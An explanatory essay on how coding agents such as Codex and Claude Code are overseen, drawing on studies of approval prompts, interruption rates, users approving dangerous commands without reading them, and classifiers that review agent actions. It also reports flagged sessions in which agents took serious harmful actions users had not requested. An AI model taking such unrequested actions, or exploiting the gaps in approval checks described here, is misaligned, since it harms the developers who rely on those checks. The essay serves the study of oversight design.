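Coding agents are programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands for a developer. In its documentation for one such agent, Codex, OpenAI describes two controls. A sandbox restricts what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to, and an approval policy sets when it must ask the user first. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

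An agent's request for approval is a control-granting indicator, but it grants control of a whole action rather than a share of the steering. If a developer approves a command that deletes old log files, they authorise the whole command and can't influence how it runs, except perhaps by stopping it. A pilot on loose rein can keep adjusting what the automation does while it does it. The agent also pauses until the developer answers, whereas a lander keeps falling while its pilot decides.

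A standing permission lets an agent take a whole class of actions without asking each time. This removes interruptions, but it also makes the absence of a prompt ambiguous, much like a still stick in horse-mode. The agent may have done nothing risky, or it may have done something risky under a permission the developer granted last month and has forgotten.

### How approval changes with experience

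Developers of coding agents have records of these choices on a larger scale than any simulator study. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The study also measured interruptions per turn, the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted around 9%.

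Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though part of the rise in interruptions may occur because people who have approved everything in advance can't stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users probably also interrupt more often than less experienced users in the same approval mode. If sessions were of similar length, the difference between modes could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it, and a gap that large seems unlikely.

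Whether experience causes the change is less certain. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more automatic approval from the start. The product also required users to approve every action by default, so new users' behaviour partly reflects a setting they hadn't yet changed.

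*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic had found the opposite, that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it. The two studies may not have counted the same things, because Anthropic's categories included offering a choice of approaches and requesting passwords. The developers in SWE-chat were also early adopters working on public code.

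Most correcting happens without an interruption. In the same sessions, users rejected or corrected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, which suggests that users still check code they didn't write. But a correction made after the agent's turn can't stop a harmful command that ran during it.

The autonomy that developers give software agents varies more by developer than by activity. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. A display that suits the average developer could therefore be wrong for many others.

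### Whether people read the prompt

In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The figure is high partly because it includes anyone who did so for even one type. For single types, it ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve actions without looking closely (61%, compared with 67% of everyone else). Those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), and Wu and colleagues found that this difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. The answers are self-reported, and some developers may not notice how little they read.

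Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests more strongly that users are careless with prompts, although plans may simply need changing more often.

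The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is strong evidence that people can grant authority without registering what they are granting. The exact rate is less reliable, since the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The catch rate also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The experiment didn't compare different prompts, and one that highlighted what the command would delete, or appeared only for unusual commands, might have done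 much better than the one people saw. Wu and colleagues found a hint of this. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without close review, though they may just be more careful in general.

### Software that approves software

Companies have responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent at OpenAI that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In their example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7, and only 3 of the refusals ended with a question to the user. They argue that frequent prompts are a risk because frustrated users remove the restrictions or write very broad rules, such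 as allowing every command that begins with "python".

Anthropic reports similar habits among its users. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the reviewing classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the person.

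This design could easily cause mode confusion because the automated mode sets aside a user's broadest standing permission rules, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who left automated review to supervise more closely could therefore end up with no check on some commands. A useful control-state display here would list the permissions currently in force.

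Both companies are arguing for their own products, and their usage records aren't enough to establish whether automated review is safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in the automated mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. It is also unclear how people will handle the few prompts that remain. They might pay more attention to each one, or they might have lost track of the task by the time it appears.

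To stop an agent, a person needs a control for doing so and some view of what the agent is doing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the documentation for 30 agents and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Only five offered a mode for watching critical actions live, and agents that operate a web browser gave people little opportunity to intervene partway through.

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) sets out 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents based on large language models, drawing on a workshop with 15 experts and 93 empirical papers. Workshop participants thought the person should have overall control, but accepted that control sometimes shifts and that the team must then ensure a proper handover. The guidelines call for coordinating tasks "through shared initiative", making the agent's work visible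 to the team, and correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. None of the 24 headings mentions a handover or an indicator of who has control.

Ten more experts then tried using the guidelines to prevent failures in written scenarios, and found the guidelines more relevant to workplaces than to consumer services such as a travel assistant. No team worked with the guidelines, so the evaluation covers only whether experts find the advice clear and relevant. One workshop participant said that nobody wants an explanation for every click, and the fall in refusals after 50 prompts suggests that people don't want a request for permission every time either.
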